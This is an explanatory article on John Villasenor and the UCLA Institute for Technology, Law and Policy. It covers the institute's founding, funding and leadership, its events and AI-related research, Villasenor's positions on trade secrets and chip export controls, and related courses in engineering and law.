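# John Villasenor and the UCLA Institute for Technology, Law and Policy

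## How the institute was set up and what Villasenor's position in it is

John Villasenor is a professor of electrical engineering, law, public policy and management at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). He writes about legal and policy questions raised by digital technologies, including who should be held responsible when an automated product injures someone. He is also one of two faculty co-directors of the UCLA Institute for Technology, Law and Policy (ITLP), which the UCLA School of Law and the UCLA Samueli School of Engineering opened together in January 2020. The co-directors share the academic leadership of the institute alongside their own teaching and research, and a separate executive director runs it from day to day. Villasenor and the institute work on the same subjects, so it is easy to credit one with the other's work.

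### From imaging to law

Villasenor spent several years developing imaging technology at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and joined UCLA's engineering faculty in 1992, according to UCLA Law's 2020 announcement of the institute, *UCLA Launches Institute to Explore Legal, Policy Impact of Emerging Tech*. He has kept his engineering post and added appointments in public policy, management and law.

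Villasenor's interest in law is much older than the institute. UCLA Samueli's faculty profile, *John Villasenor*, lists a 2012 article on self-incrimination in the digital era, written with Vivek Mohan. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, made him a nonresident senior fellow in 2011. In April 2014, almost six years before the institute opened, it published his paper on driverless cars and products liability, the law that holds makers and sellers responsible for injuries caused by defective products. He testified before House subcommittees on copyright in 2014 and on drones in 2015. Stanford's Hoover Institution gave him fellowships for two academic years, from 2014 to 2016. During the same period he was still publishing technical papers with Lok-Won Kim on defending computer chips against attacks built into the hardware.

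At the launch, Villasenor explained joining the two fields by saying that "we cannot look at technology alone" if society is to get the full benefit of new inventions, because legal and policy frameworks matter too. In UCLA Samueli's *Q&A with Professor John Villasenor*, an interview from his time as the institute's director, he gave the example of algorithmic bias. Everyone agrees that an algorithm should be unbiased, he said, but there are many ways to measure bias, and an algorithm that satisfies one measure will typically fail another. Someone has to choose between the measures, and he wanted that choice to draw on both mathematics and law. He also said that technology moves fast enough to leave the law behind, and that he hoped to bring the legal discussion forward so that it could keep up with innovation and encourage more of it. In both statements he treats law mainly as a way to get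 more out of technology, and much less as a way to restrain it.

### The launch and its donors

UCLA announced the institute on 16 January 2020. The two schools said it would study advances in artificial intelligence (AI), autonomous vehicles, robotics and new forms of digital media, and identify the benefits and risks of each. The institute held its first symposium, on algorithms in criminal justice, eight days later.

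*New institute explores implications of modern technology on public policy* (Oruganti, 2020), an article in the student newspaper, the *Daily Bruin*, reported some of the early plans. Villasenor said that he also expected work on digital privacy and cybersecurity, and that the institute would hire undergraduates and graduate students for its research. Richard Re, the law professor who was to direct it with him, hoped it would become a resource for policymakers at every level of government. Bill Kisliuk, who ran communications for the law school, said engineers would learn early which legal obstacles an invention faced, and law students would work out how the law could or should apply to new products.

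A five-year grant of $10.25 million paid for the institute. UCLA named four donors: the Charles Koch Foundation, the philanthropist Brad Jones, and the family foundations of the Troeshes and of Anthony and Jeanne Pritzker. The Koch foundation funds university research on subjects such as criminal justice, free expression and economic opportunity. In *UCLA Brings Together Engineering and Law Scholars* (2020), it put its own share at $4 million, about 39 percent of the total, so the other three donors gave the remaining $6.25 million.

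Fundraising began before the public launch. The foundation's agreement with the university took effect on 16 October 2019. Its opening clause, published in Law Insider's *Grant Agreement* (2020), describes a joint effort by several donors to raise the full $10.25 million. Villasenor told UCLA Samueli that without donors the institute "simply wouldn't exist," because the agencies that usually fund university research had been less active where technology meets law.

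In an undated petition, *Protect UCLA from the Koch Network!*, UnKoch My Campus, a group that campaigns against the Koch foundation's giving to universities, objected to the foundation's funding of the institute. The group accuses the foundation of using university gifts to buy influence over hiring, curriculum and research, and cites the $4 million for the institute and more than $300,000 in other gifts to UCLA. It gives no instance of interference at the institute itself.

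The foundation responds to criticism of this kind in general terms. Its web page *Major Grant Agreements* says that it publishes its agreements for all major, multi-year university grants, and its announcement of the UCLA gift linked to that agreement. The Charles Koch Foundation's template for such contracts, *Grant Agreement* (2021), opens with a clause on academic freedom, but the agreement UCLA signed may differ. Publishing agreements addresses concerns about secrecy better than concerns about influence, because a donor can shape a field by choosing whom to fund.

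The institute's leaders published differing views on AI regulation during the grant years, rather than a single position a donor might have paid for, so their publications give the petition little support. UCLA ITLP's *Annual Report 2023-24* (2024) lists an article by Michael Karanicolas, then executive director, on how tougher AI policies could protect people from deepfakes. It also lists a piece by Villasenor warning that the White House's executive order on AI could make the United States more vulnerable to cyberattack.

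### Who has led the institute

Villasenor and Re started as co-directors. Re had clerked for Justice Anthony Kennedy at the US Supreme Court and had taught law at UCLA since 2014. UCLA Law Magazine's *UCLA Launches Institute to Explore Legal, Policy Impact of Emerging Tech* (fall 2020) reprints the launch announcement almost word for word, but it omits Re's name, biography and quotation and states that Villasenor "serves as director," without explaining the change.

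UCLA was meanwhile trying to hire an executive director. It opened the search on 25 March 2020 with a deadline of 29 May, as the Islamic Law Blog's *Call for Applications* (2020) records, and then advertised the post again with a deadline of 25 September. Villasenor therefore seems to have led the institute without a partner or a full-time manager for part of its first year, and the institute's work from those months is the easiest to credit to him.

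After the search, UCLA Law introduced Karanicolas, a specialist in freedom of expression, transparency and digital rights, as the institute's first executive director. The second advertisement suggests that he arrived no earlier than autumn 2020. By the 2023–24 academic year, the institute again had two faculty co-directors, Villasenor and Mark McKenna, a law professor who writes mainly on trademarks and design.

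The search for Karanicolas's successor opened on 26 August 2024 and applications closed on 23 October, according to UCLA's advertisement (2024). The law school announced its choice on 27 May 2025 in UCLA Law's *Julia Powles joins the Institute for Technology, Law and Policy* (2025). Powles came from the University of Western Australia, where she had directed a technology policy lab, and she also became tech policy lead for DataX, UCLA's university-wide data science initiative. The law school praised her "unflinching analyses of how tech firms evade and distort regulation." This emphasis differs considerably from Villasenor's hope that law might spur innovation, and a reader who knows only one of them could easily mistake that person's views for the institute's.

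In December 2026, UCLA ITLP still lists Powles as executive director and McKenna and Villasenor as faculty co-directors. Villasenor is the only one of the three who was there at the start. His engineering school calls him the institute's "founder," but UCLA did not use that word in the launch statement, where it credited the two schools and named him and Re as equals. The title is reasonable for the only leader who has stayed throughout, as long as it isn't taken to mean that he set up the institute alone.

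### What the co-directors and the executive director do

When UCLA advertised the post of executive director in 2020, it gave the holder overall strategic and operational responsibility for the institute's programming, staff, fundraising, budget and mission, "working with" the faculty directors. In the 2024 advertisement, UCLA kept those responsibilities and specified that the executive director reports to both the faculty directors and an associate dean of the law school, and works under their general guidance. UCLA also added the duties of developing courses and other training for students and helping graduates find careers in the field. The post is full-time and year-round, with an estimated salary of $170,000 to $215,000.

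The co-directors' duties appear mostly in advertisements for other jobs. They guide the executive director and have a say in larger plans. The most recent advertisement, UCLA Law's *Project Director of Strategic Development and Partnerships* (2026), describes a job raising money and building partnerships for the institute. The project director would work with the co-directors on overall strategy, the budget for a planned technology law clinic and the design of a network of industry members, but would report to Powles rather than to McKenna or Villasenor. Nothing in these advertisements requires a co-director to run a program or design the institute's courses, though either professor may choose to do so.

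UCLA Law's 2026 feature *Harnessing our strengths to meet the AI revolution* fits this division. In it, Powles describes the research she leads and the themes she wants the institute to take up next, and McKenna speaks as faculty co-director about AI and legal education. Villasenor does not appear, but this proves little by itself, since the law school was writing about its own response to AI and his original department is in engineering. Still, the feature is consistent with the advertisements on who sets the program, so a project the institute has run since Karanicolas arrived counts as Villasenor's work only if his name is on it.

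### Money after the first grant

The founding grant covered five years, so it would have ended around the start of 2025. By then the institute had some other income. The institute and two engineers, Yuan Tian of UCLA and Yinzhi Cao of Johns Hopkins University, won a National Science Foundation grant in 2023–24 to develop machine-learning tools that assess privacy. Several law firms and the Chinese technology company Alibaba sponsored a copyright symposium that the institute hosted. Such support pays for a particular project or event and covers little of the institute's salaries and running costs.

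A larger sum was due from a lawsuit against Google. Users had accused the company of tracking and storing their locations even after they switched off a setting called "Location History." Google agreed to pay $62 million without admitting liability. Split among an estimated 247.7 million people, that came to about 25 cents each before costs, so the two sides proposed a *cy pres* settlement. In this kind of settlement, a court sends the money to nonprofits whose work indirectly benefits the people harmed, because it cannot sensibly be divided among them. After lawyers' fees and expenses, $42.64 million remained for 21 recipients. The institute was one of them and, according to its annual report, stood to receive $1 million.

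That is about half of an average recipient's share, and roughly what the founding grant supplied every six months. Judge Edward Davila noted in the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Settlement Approval* (2024) that the recipients had agreed to spend the money solely on data privacy advocacy and public knowledge of the subject, and to report on their spending every six months. The institute therefore could not use it as general support for its work on AI.

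Three members of the class appealed. Their lawyers argued in the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *In re Google Location History Litigation* that the court could have paid Google's users through a claims process. If 1.5 percent of them applied, each would have received a little under $17 before costs. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected the challenge by two votes to one on 26 August 2026. The majority wrote in *In re Google Location History Litigation* (2026) that a claims process would leave out the other 98.5 percent, while Judge Danielle Forrest, dissenting, found no proof that the money was impossible to distribute. The objectors had attacked nine recipients by name, but not UCLA.

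The appeal kept the settlement in dispute for more than two years. The August ruling removed a large obstacle, but as of early December 2026 there is no public confirmation that the institute has received its $1 million.

UCLA has not announced funding on a similar scale to replace the founding grant, and the 2026 advertisement suggests that the institute still needs it. UCLA Law asked the project director to find money for the institute's "core operations" and to "diversify and stabilize" its funding base. The planned clinic also needs founding donors. The industry network is meant to bring in contributions and sponsorship from law and technology companies, which could revive the worry about donors' influence. The school told applicants to manage members' expectations in keeping with the institute's commitment to independent research. It had funding to employ the project director for one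 year, and any renewal would depend on finding more.

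## The institute's research, events and policy work on AI

The institute held its first symposium, "Algorithmic Criminal Justice?", on 24 January 2020. Police and courts were increasingly using algorithms, and the organizers wanted to discuss how to find and reduce bias in them and whether AI-based ones raised distinct problems. The event page, UCLA Institute for Technology, Law & Policy's *Algorithmic Criminal Justice?* (2022), lists three more questions: how government and private companies should share the work of building and checking these tools, how to encourage innovation while guarding against its dangers, and how to make algorithms strengthen civil liberties.

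Four panels discussed the design of algorithms, policing, court decisions, and regulation and oversight. Richard Re, then Villasenor's co-director, moderated the panel on court decisions. Villasenor moderated the panel on regulation and oversight, whose members were Jane Bambauer of the University of Arizona, Gary Marchant of Arizona State University, Ken Meyer of the Los Angeles District Attorney's Office and Mohammad Tajsar of the American Civil Liberties Union of Southern California. The other three panels consisted entirely of academics. The keynote speaker was Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, then a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that acts against unfair business practices.

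Villasenor's questions as a moderator are weak evidence of his own opinions, but he has set out his views on algorithms in sentencing elsewhere. Andrew Selbst, a UCLA law professor who spoke on the panel about court decisions, has since appeared more often than Villasenor in the institute's AI program.

### Talks, workshops and the research group

Most of the institute's events are much smaller. Its regular format is the Tech Talk, a lunchtime seminar with a visiting speaker or a UCLA faculty member. In the 2023–24 academic year, the institute ran or co-hosted 22 events of all kinds and reported a total attendance of 1,157, or about 53 people per event. The total counts people once for each event they attended.

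Four of the 22 were mainly about AI:

| Date | Event | Attendance |
|---|---|---|
| 7 September 2023 | Representative Ted Lieu on his bill for a national AI commission | 85 |
| 25 October 2023 | Andrew Selbst on how the FTC could act against unfair AI where discrimination law falls short | 67 |
| 3 November 2023 | Full-day workshop on technology and legal practice, with the Beverly Hills Bar Association | 60 |
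| 29 January 2024 | The Spanish scholar Jordi Nieva Fenoll on AI in criminal trials | 47 |

Together they drew 259 people, just over a fifth of the year's total attendance. The rest of the program covered subjects such as cryptocurrency, virtual reality and European platform law. An event on copyright had the year's largest audience, with 118 people.

On 15 October 2024 the institute hosted a conversation about AI with Jessica Rosenworcel, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US broadcasting and telephone networks. Three weeks later Ben Saul, a United Nations special rapporteur, and Sophia Goodfriend of Harvard discussed the use of AI in the Gaza war. In spring 2025, according to the institute's *Annual Report 2024-25*, Robert Kang of Loyola Law School gave lawyers a technical introduction to AI, and Laura Pedraza-Farina of UCLA spoke about what AI still could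 not do. The institute published no attendance figures for these talks.

Villasenor does not appear as a speaker in the event lists for either year. He may have helped plan some of the program, but credit for these events belongs to the people who presented them and to the staff under Michael Karanicolas, then the executive director.

The institute's research group brings together lawyers, engineers and students from across Southern California every two weeks to discuss unfinished work. Selbst convenes it with Julia Powles, the institute's current executive director, and Nina Toft Djanegara, a fellow. In 2025–26, according to the institute's *ITLP Research Group*, Shazeda Ahmed presented work on what "value" means in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Frances Hung, a law student, proposed that when people ask AI for legal help, it should question them to fill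 gaps in the facts. Villasenor presented a paper on AI and trade secrets.

Powles's events have been more critical of the technology industry. On 6 April 2026 the UCLA Institute for Technology, Law & Policy and two partners screened *Ghost in the Machine*, a documentary that traces AI's historical roots to eugenics, and Powles moderated the discussion afterwards. Later that month Olivier Sylvain came to talk about his book on how large technology companies took control of the internet. By contrast, the organizers of the 2020 symposium had asked, among other things, how to "spur technological innovation." These few events are weak evidence of a change in direction, but they match the views for which the law school praised Powles when it hired her.

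### Checking summaries and authenticating images

The institute has also supported technical research, including a project led by computer scientist Nanyun Peng on hallucinations, the false or unsupported statements that AI language models sometimes produce. Her group's system, AMRFact, checks whether a summary agrees with the document it summarizes. AMR stands for Abstract Meaning Representation, a way of diagramming a sentence's meaning to show who did what to whom.

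To build AMRFact, the researchers converted accurate summaries into diagrams. They introduced a mistake into each diagram, such as swapping the buyer and the seller in a sale, and turned it back into text, which produced summaries that read naturally but were wrong. After filtering out the poor examples, they trained a program to tell the accurate summaries from the altered ones. The program outperformed earlier systems, and the group presented it in 2024 at a major conference on computational linguistics.

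AMRFact compares a summary with its source but cannot check whether the source is true. It could help a lawyer notice that an AI tool had misreported a witness statement, but it would pass an accurate summary of a false statement. The institute planned to draw on the work in policy debates about professional uses of AI and to connect it with research on AI in newsrooms.

Yuan Tian, an electrical and computer engineer, led a project to help courts decide whether they can trust an image. Because no one could reliably tell from an image alone whether AI had produced it, Tian set out to mark trustworthy images with a watermark in their data. A court could later check the watermark, and an intact one would give some assurance that nobody had used AI to alter the image after it was marked. A missing watermark would prove very little, since most genuine photographs don't carry one, and an intact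 one couldn't show that the scene wasn't staged.

In 2024, the institute said that Tian aimed to develop the watermarking system. Its list of selected publications for 2025 includes three papers by Tian, all about privacy, so it is unclear how far the project got.

Both projects were engineering research to which the institute added legal and policy questions. The institute does not connect Villasenor with either one. Law and engineering students worked together more directly on a third project. One student from each school studied how AI could spread disinformation in rural and minor election races that get little news coverage. Karanicolas supervised the research, which was done in partnership with Report for America, a nonprofit that supports local journalism.

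Karanicolas was also responsible for much of the institute's policy work on AI in those years. He testified to California state senators about government uses of AI. The institute also sent the US Copyright Office a memo opposing copyright protection for works made purely by AI. Student researchers led the drafting of the memo.

### Villasenor's case for trade secrets

Villasenor's own policy work on AI has dealt mainly with intellectual property and with competition between the United States and China. In March 2024 he spoke at the US Patent and Trademark Office's public symposium on AI and intellectual property. That year he also published law review articles on generative AI in patent applications and on AI and trade secrets, and he adapted parts of the trade secrets article for Congress.

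Villasenor testified before a House Judiciary subcommittee on 7 May 2025. The institute included the testimony in its annual account of public policy work, but he told the subcommittee he was giving his own views and did not represent any organization. In his written statement, he also said he had "founded" the institute.

In *Trade Secrets and the Global AI Arms Race*, Villasenor (2025) argued that the American lead in AI depends on trade secrets, because companies will not invest heavily in methods that rivals can take. A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. Even companies that call their models "open" usually hold back the training data, the source code or the methods, though they may publish a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training.

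He worried most that regulators would force companies to disclose these secrets. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked, would have required some companies to tell the government how they protected their model weights and where they kept their largest computing clusters. Villasenor predicted that foreign hackers would break into any database of such reports and then use it to break into the companies. He cited the theft, disclosed in 2015, of government records on 21.5 million people.

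He objected most strongly to rules that demand details of how a system works before there is any sign of a flaw, but he did not oppose all disclosure. He also thought companies could abuse trade secret law, and said they should not use it to escape liability or to stop engineers from taking their general skills to a new employer. If an AI product leads to a lawsuit, a judge can let outside experts examine its code under an order that keeps it confidential.

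The most original part of the testimony is about trade secrets that no human knows. Suppose an AI system adapts until it is running an algorithm its makers no longer understand. An employee has the system write a description of the algorithm, leaves the company with the description unread, then studies it and starts a rival company. Villasenor argued that the first company should still own the secret, even though no human knew it when the employee left, because the legal test is whether other people know the information and the law does not explicitly require the owner to know it. To sue, however, the company would have to learn enough about its algorithm to describe it to the court.

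Villasenor's 2025–26 paper for the research group examines another part of the same legal definition. Information is not a trade secret if others can readily work it out by legitimate means. AI makes that condition harder to apply because a capable model may quickly work out what would once have taken experts months.

Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology disagreed with Villasenor about transparency at the same hearing. She said that what companies most need to protect, such as their models and algorithms, overlaps little with what the public most needs to know, such as the results of safety tests and the goals that developers train a model to pursue. According to the transcript in the House Judiciary Committee's *Protecting Our Edge* (2025), she suggested that companies could send information that falls into both categories to the government through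 secure channels, or that independent auditors could inspect it inside the company under a confidentiality agreement.

Toner also wanted to know how companies manage security risks, which is close to the information Villasenor feared hackers would steal. Auditors who leave the files with the companies would largely meet his objection, but a secure channel to the government would not, because the government would still hold a collection worth stealing. Asked by Representative Hank Johnson, Villasenor conceded that disclosure rules could generally avoid touching trade secrets, though he said it would depend on the industry.

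### Chip exports

Villasenor has also criticized US limits on exports of the advanced chips that companies use to train AI. In *The tension between AI export control and U.S. AI innovation* (Brookings, 2024), he pointed out that cloud computing left a loophole in the limits on China, since a company can use a chip without possessing it. But he warned that closing it could damage AI research at American universities.

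His most detailed criticism was of the "AI diffusion rule," which the Biden administration issued in its final week. The rule gave the United States and 18 other countries, the top tier, mostly unrestricted access to chips and kept about two dozen others, including China and Russia, under a near-total ban. About 150 countries fell in between. A top-tier company with special authorization could place no more than 25 percent of its AI computing power outside the top tier, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside it.

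In Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025), Villasenor predicted that each company would respond to those percentages by concentrating on three large markets, perhaps including India and Brazil, because three shares of 7 percent use up 21 of the available 25. Smaller countries would get very little and would look for other suppliers, which would bring them closer to China. The authorized companies would also build close ties with their regulators and press them to preserve the companies' privileges.

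The Commerce Department withdrew the rule in May 2025, a day before companies had to comply, and tightened other chip controls at the same time. Its reasons for the withdrawal, as reported in The Digital Insider's *US slams brakes on AI Diffusion Rule, hardens chip export curbs*, included the burden on American companies and the harm to relations with other countries. These reasons overlap with Villasenor's, but there is no sign that his article influenced the decision.

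The Chinese company DeepSeek reported training powerful models with a fraction of the usual computing power. In Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), Villasenor argued that, if DeepSeek's figures were accurate, the controls "may actually be accelerating" China's progress because a shortage of chips had pushed Chinese engineers to use them more efficiently.

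Toner gave the subcommittee a different account. She said that DeepSeek had bought many of its chips in 2023, before the United States closed a gap in its controls, and that its chief executive saw access to computing power as his biggest constraint. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) supports part of each position: the controls appear to limit Chinese companies' computing power, but they did not prevent DeepSeek from releasing a strong and much cheaper model. The release is good evidence that controls can fail to stop a rival, but weaker evidence that they speed one up, because DeepSeek might have advanced even faster with more chips.

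### Where Villasenor and Powles disagree

In his testimony, Villasenor also attacked what he called "fear-based regulation" more broadly. He rejected the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence, and he opposed any system of rules meant to slow AI to the pace of policymakers. In September 2026 he was one of many contributors to *Is the AI existential threat real* (Klein, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings piece on the same question. The piece has so many contributors that its byline doesn't show whether his own view has changed.

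He compared AI to the internet, arguing that if the federal government had deliberately slowed the internet's growth in the mid-1990s, it would have done far more harm than good. He added that much existing law applies to AI. A bank that uses an AI system to discriminate in home loans, for example, breaks the Fair Housing Act just as it would without one. He would therefore limit new rules to harms that existing law does not cover.

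In UCLA Law's 2026 feature on AI, Powles argued that people expect regulators to oversee medicines, cars and food, yet AI systems have entered schools and workplaces with very little scrutiny. Citing education officials at UNESCO, she said that a new textbook often needs several levels of approval before a school can use it, while ChatGPT reached millions of students with almost none. She thinks it is a mistake to say that technology inevitably outruns the law, because governments never applied many of the ordinary safeguards. As the institute's director, Villasenor had expressed a view close to the one she rejects when he spoke of technology leaving the law behind.

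Villasenor and Powles differ mainly over when the law should step in. In Villasenor's bank example, the law provides a remedy after someone has been harmed, while medicines and textbooks go through checks before anyone uses them. Neither thinks that AI needs an entirely new kind of law, and Powles does not aim to slow innovation.

A remedy after the fact works well when the injured person can recognize the harm and prove its cause. But if an AI system unfairly rejects someone's loan application, that person may never learn why, which supports Powles's position. Advance checks are easier to design for a product with one main purpose, such as a drug, than for a general system with thousands of uses. This is a point for Villasenor, who told Congress that no single policy would suit every use of AI. A rule for particular uses, such as AI in classrooms, would partly satisfy both, but Villasenor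 would first ask whether existing law already dealt with the harm.

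## Courses for engineers and for lawyers

Villasenor was teaching technology policy to engineers and law students years before the institute opened. In 2011 he went to the public policy department of UCLA's Luskin School of Public Affairs and offered to create a course on the subject, he told the campus publication *UCLA Today*. Albert Carnesale, a former UCLA chancellor who taught in the department, was also interested, and they created the course together.

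They were teaching it for the third time when Fricano interviewed Villasenor. Their students came from public affairs, law, management, engineering, medicine and the College of Letters and Science, and Villasenor told the class that it might have the most varied mix of students on campus. The topics included digital privacy, drones, cybersecurity, climate change, nuclear proliferation and genetic testing. UCLA offers a course of this kind jointly in electrical engineering and public policy, according to the *Science, Technology, and Public Policy* page on Bruinwalk, the *Daily Bruin*'s course review site.

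On another Bruinwalk page, *John D Villasenor*, a student reviewed what appears to be the same course in winter 2017. The class met for two hours a week to discuss a current issue, such as autonomous vehicles or genetic engineering. Students wrote four policy memos of six to eight pages, each due a week after Villasenor assigned it, and earned good grades if they answered the question and proposed reasonable solutions. If this one student's account is accurate, Villasenor was teaching about autonomous vehicles three years before the institute was founded.

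His other early course on law, "Intellectual Property for Technology Entrepreneurs and Managers," was for business students at UCLA's Anderson School of Management. It covered patents, copyright, trademarks and trade secrets, and he wanted it to enable managers to plan an intellectual property strategy for a global market. The catalog description in Bruinwalk's *EL ENGR M293*, for a course that management and electrical engineering offered jointly, closely matches his account but adds patent licensing, litigation and the pitfalls of open source software. Villasenor taught the Anderson course long before he testified to Congress about trade secrets.

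He also helped start the Luskin school's Digital Technologies Initiative, a program that held panels on subjects such as digital music and the future of news. Students, professors and companies met outside experts there, much as they later would at the institute's events. Villasenor was therefore already teaching law and policy before the institute existed, though it could have changed what he taught or how many students he reached.

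### Engineering courses after 2020

The institute's faculty and staff taught six courses in the 2023–24 academic year, according to UCLA ITLP:

| Course | School | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Technology and Law | Engineering | 80 |
| Technology and Society | Engineering | 40 |
| Ethics and Responsibility in Technology | Engineering | 20 |
| Digital Technologies and the Constitution | Law | 23 |
| Design Law | Law | 23 |
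| Information Policy Lab | Law | 12 |

The engineering courses filled 140 places and the law courses 58. UCLA ITLP did not name the instructors in this list, so the figures do not measure Villasenor's own teaching.

The engineering school has used the title "Technology and Society" for both Engineering 2, a two-unit course for freshmen, and Engineering 182EW, a four-unit course that also meets the school's writing requirement. Bruinwalk's *Technology and Society* gives the catalog description of 182EW, which includes driverless cars, algorithms and AI, cryptocurrencies and the effect of technology on jobs.

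There is good evidence that Villasenor taught Engineering 2. On Bruinwalk's *John D Villasenor* page for the general engineering department, a student reviewed a two-unit class Villasenor taught in spring 2021 that combined engineering with public policy. The student praised the lectures, found the discussion sections dull and recalled a writing assignment at the end. The page also has five sets of grades for Villasenor, so he probably taught the course several times. He may also have taught the 40 students of 2023–24, but nothing confirms it.

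The engineering school first offered Engineering 2 in winter 2020, the quarter the institute opened. UCLA Samueli School of Engineering's *Proposal regarding Engineering 96 and Engineering 2* explained that the school wanted students to think about the social setting of their work from the start of their training. The course uses historical and current examples to introduce ethical, policy and legal questions about technology. The school presented it as part of its own plan to bring social questions into engineering degrees, although the timing might suggest a link to the institute.

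Engineering 2 was voluntary at first, though four majors tried letting students combine it with a hands-on design course to meet a general education requirement. It became more important when departments looked for another way to meet the school's ethics requirement. In November 2023 the mechanical and aerospace engineering faculty voted 19 to 0, with one abstention, to let their students use it for that purpose.

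In *Support for change to the school-wide Ethics requirement*, Eldredge (2023) cited students' dissatisfaction with the existing ethics classes as one reason for the change. He acknowledged that a two-unit course might look like a cut in ethics teaching, but said students would also meet ethical questions in their other courses, including the design projects at the end of the degree.

Villasenor has taught Engineering 2, which now meets the ethics requirement for majors in aerospace, computer, electrical and mechanical engineering, according to the UCLA Samueli School of Engineering. The school recommended the course to students in these majors who were due to graduate in spring or summer 2026, because it had few other ethics classes to offer.

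### Ethics for Computer Science

The institute's part in another engineering course, Ethics for Computer Science, is much clearer. Engineering students had asked for more teaching on ethics, and the engineering school approached the institute for a new curriculum. Alessia Zornetta, then a doctoral student at the institute, designed the course.

UCLA's engineering students were already studying ethics in a general course, "Engineering and Society." AIChE's *An Ethics and Society Course for Engineering Undergraduates* (2025) dates that course to about 20 years earlier. Zornetta added a course for computer science students, with examples from the systems they were likely to build.

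*Ethics for Computer Scientists*, a course syllabus from the UCLA Samueli School of Engineering, begins with Western and non-Western ethical theory. Students then spend a week each on bias, privacy, trust, responsible AI, labor, the environment and the automation of government decisions. The last week covers quantum computing, bioengineering and artificial general intelligence, meaning AI able to do most intellectual work that people can.

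For the midterm project, worth 25 percent of the grade, teams design an application that uses AI. They identify the ethical problems it could cause, think of ways to reduce them and keep a record of their decisions. A final essay, in which each student defends a position on an ethical question, counts for 40 percent. Reading quizzes and class participation make up the rest.

Zornetta worked with UCLA's writing programs on a second version that also meets the writing requirement. Over three quarters she helped two professors prepare lectures, chose readings, designed assignments and taught discussion sections. Enrollment rose from 80 students in the first quarter to 100 in the second and 120 in the third. The UCLA Institute for Technology, Law & Policy attributed the growth to strong demand for ethics education. Some of that demand surely arose because engineers must take an ethics course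 and this one counts.

The new course did not end the shortage of places. The UCLA Samueli School of Engineering's *Ethics Requirement Options* (2026) allowed graduating students in computer science and several other majors to substitute courses from elsewhere on campus, such as biomedical ethics or moral philosophy.

The institute did not name the two professors whom Zornetta supported. Villasenor could have been one of them, but the design was Zornetta's, and the request came from the engineering school.

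### The Technology Law specialization

UCLA introduced the Technology Law specialization in fall 2023, and 52 people came to the institute's reception to hear about it. To complete the specialization, students pursuing a J.D., the standard three-year law degree, must take two core courses and at least four electives totaling at least 12 credits. UCLA Law requires a grade of B- or better in every course. Students can count additional core courses as electives.

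Electives include Artificial Intelligence Law, AI and Entertainment Law, the Information Policy Lab, antitrust, patent litigation and art law, so a student could complete the elective requirement without taking any course on AI. The law school offers a shorter version to students in its LL.M. program, an advanced degree for people who have already studied law. According to UCLA Law's *LL.M. Specialization in Technology Law*, LL.M. students take four courses and must keep a B- average across them.

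The institute has announced the specialization's first graduates twice. In its 2023–24 annual report, it said the first cohort had graduated and included photographs of four members, all from the class of 2024. A year later, it called the 22 specialists who graduated in 2025 the "inaugural cohort." It did not explain the discrepancy or say how many students had finished in 2024.

The class of 2024 was already in its final year when the specialization began, so its students probably qualified partly with courses taken earlier. The class of 2025 was the first to have two years in the program. That may be why the institute, which described the specialization as "multi-year" in the second report, started counting again.

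Villasenor has a small known role in the specialization. At a breakfast in April 2025, he and his co-director McKenna gave the graduates white cords to wear at commencement and asked what they thought of the institute's courses. The institute does not credit either professor with designing the requirements.

Villasenor may have done more through Digital Technologies and the Constitution, a course the institute's faculty and staff taught in both 2023–24 and 2024–25. He has written about keyword search warrants, which require a search company to identify people who looked up particular terms, and about whether the First Amendment protects a "right to compute." These articles suggest he would be a natural teacher for the course, but they don't establish that he taught it.

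### The Information Policy Lab

Students in the Information Policy Lab write proposals for real policy debates. UCLA Law's *Information Policy Lab* describes a weekly seminar in which small groups research a problem, consult experts and present their recommendations in writing and in person. It dates the first theme, online platforms and the news media, to fall 2022. But the UCLA Institute for Technology, Law & Policy's *Information Policy Lab* gives 2023 as the launch year and names a policy guide on platforms and journalism as the Lab's first publication.

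The next Lab dealt with virtual and extended reality. AI became a larger part of the course in spring 2025, when Melodi Dincer, a technology lawyer and affiliated fellow of the institute, redesigned it around data privacy. Students spent the first half of the semester studying privacy principles and data brokers and comparing state laws, and the second half working on projects for government and nonprofit partners.

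One group of students drafted a model bill to ban companies from using automated systems to decide workers' pay, then revised it with an organization that advocates for gig workers. Another group studied California's Delete Act, which requires the state's privacy agency to build a tool that lets residents tell all data brokers at once to stop selling their information. The Lab used the group's analysis in a formal comment to the agency and proposed new wording for its regulations.

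Students also wrote for general readers. One article on Tech Policy Press' *UCLA Institute for Technology, Law & Policy* page is about the difficulty of applying the "right to be forgotten" (a person's right to have personal information removed) to generative AI.

In spring 2026 Dincer taught the Lab with Powles, and they turned to digital replicas, which are AI copies of a person's voice or appearance. People can now make them with ordinary software from a few seconds of audio or video. Performers worry about losing work to the replicas. Fraudsters use them for scams and identity theft, and others use them to make degrading sexual images, mostly of women and girls.

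The students examined what protection people have against unauthorized copies and whether it works in practice. They had to combine privacy law, intellectual property and labor rights, because a voice actor whose employer reuses a recording has a different problem from a schoolgirl whose classmate makes a fake image. UCLA Law reported that their partners included the Consumer Federation of America, the Center for Humane Technology, the National Association of Voice Actors and Tech Justice Law.

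The pay bill would ban a use of AI in advance, an approach Powles might favor. The work on replicas also covers what a victim can do afterward, which is closer to Villasenor's approach. Villasenor has no named role in either project.

### Where students can learn about AI liability

Andrew Selbst's course Artificial Intelligence Law is the clearest place for UCLA law students to study liability for AI. He developed it and first taught it in spring 2025. It covers tort law (the civil law of wrongful injury, including products liability), employment discrimination, privacy, free speech and due process. Most of the course leads up to the European Union's AI Act and the question of how best to design regulation.

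Selbst asks his students what is really new about AI and whether it should be regulated separately. Liability is a good test of both questions. If a driverless car hits a pedestrian, a court may be able to apply the rules it already uses for defective cars, or it may find that those rules do not fit software that learned its behavior from data. Tort law can take up only part of the semester because the course covers many fields.

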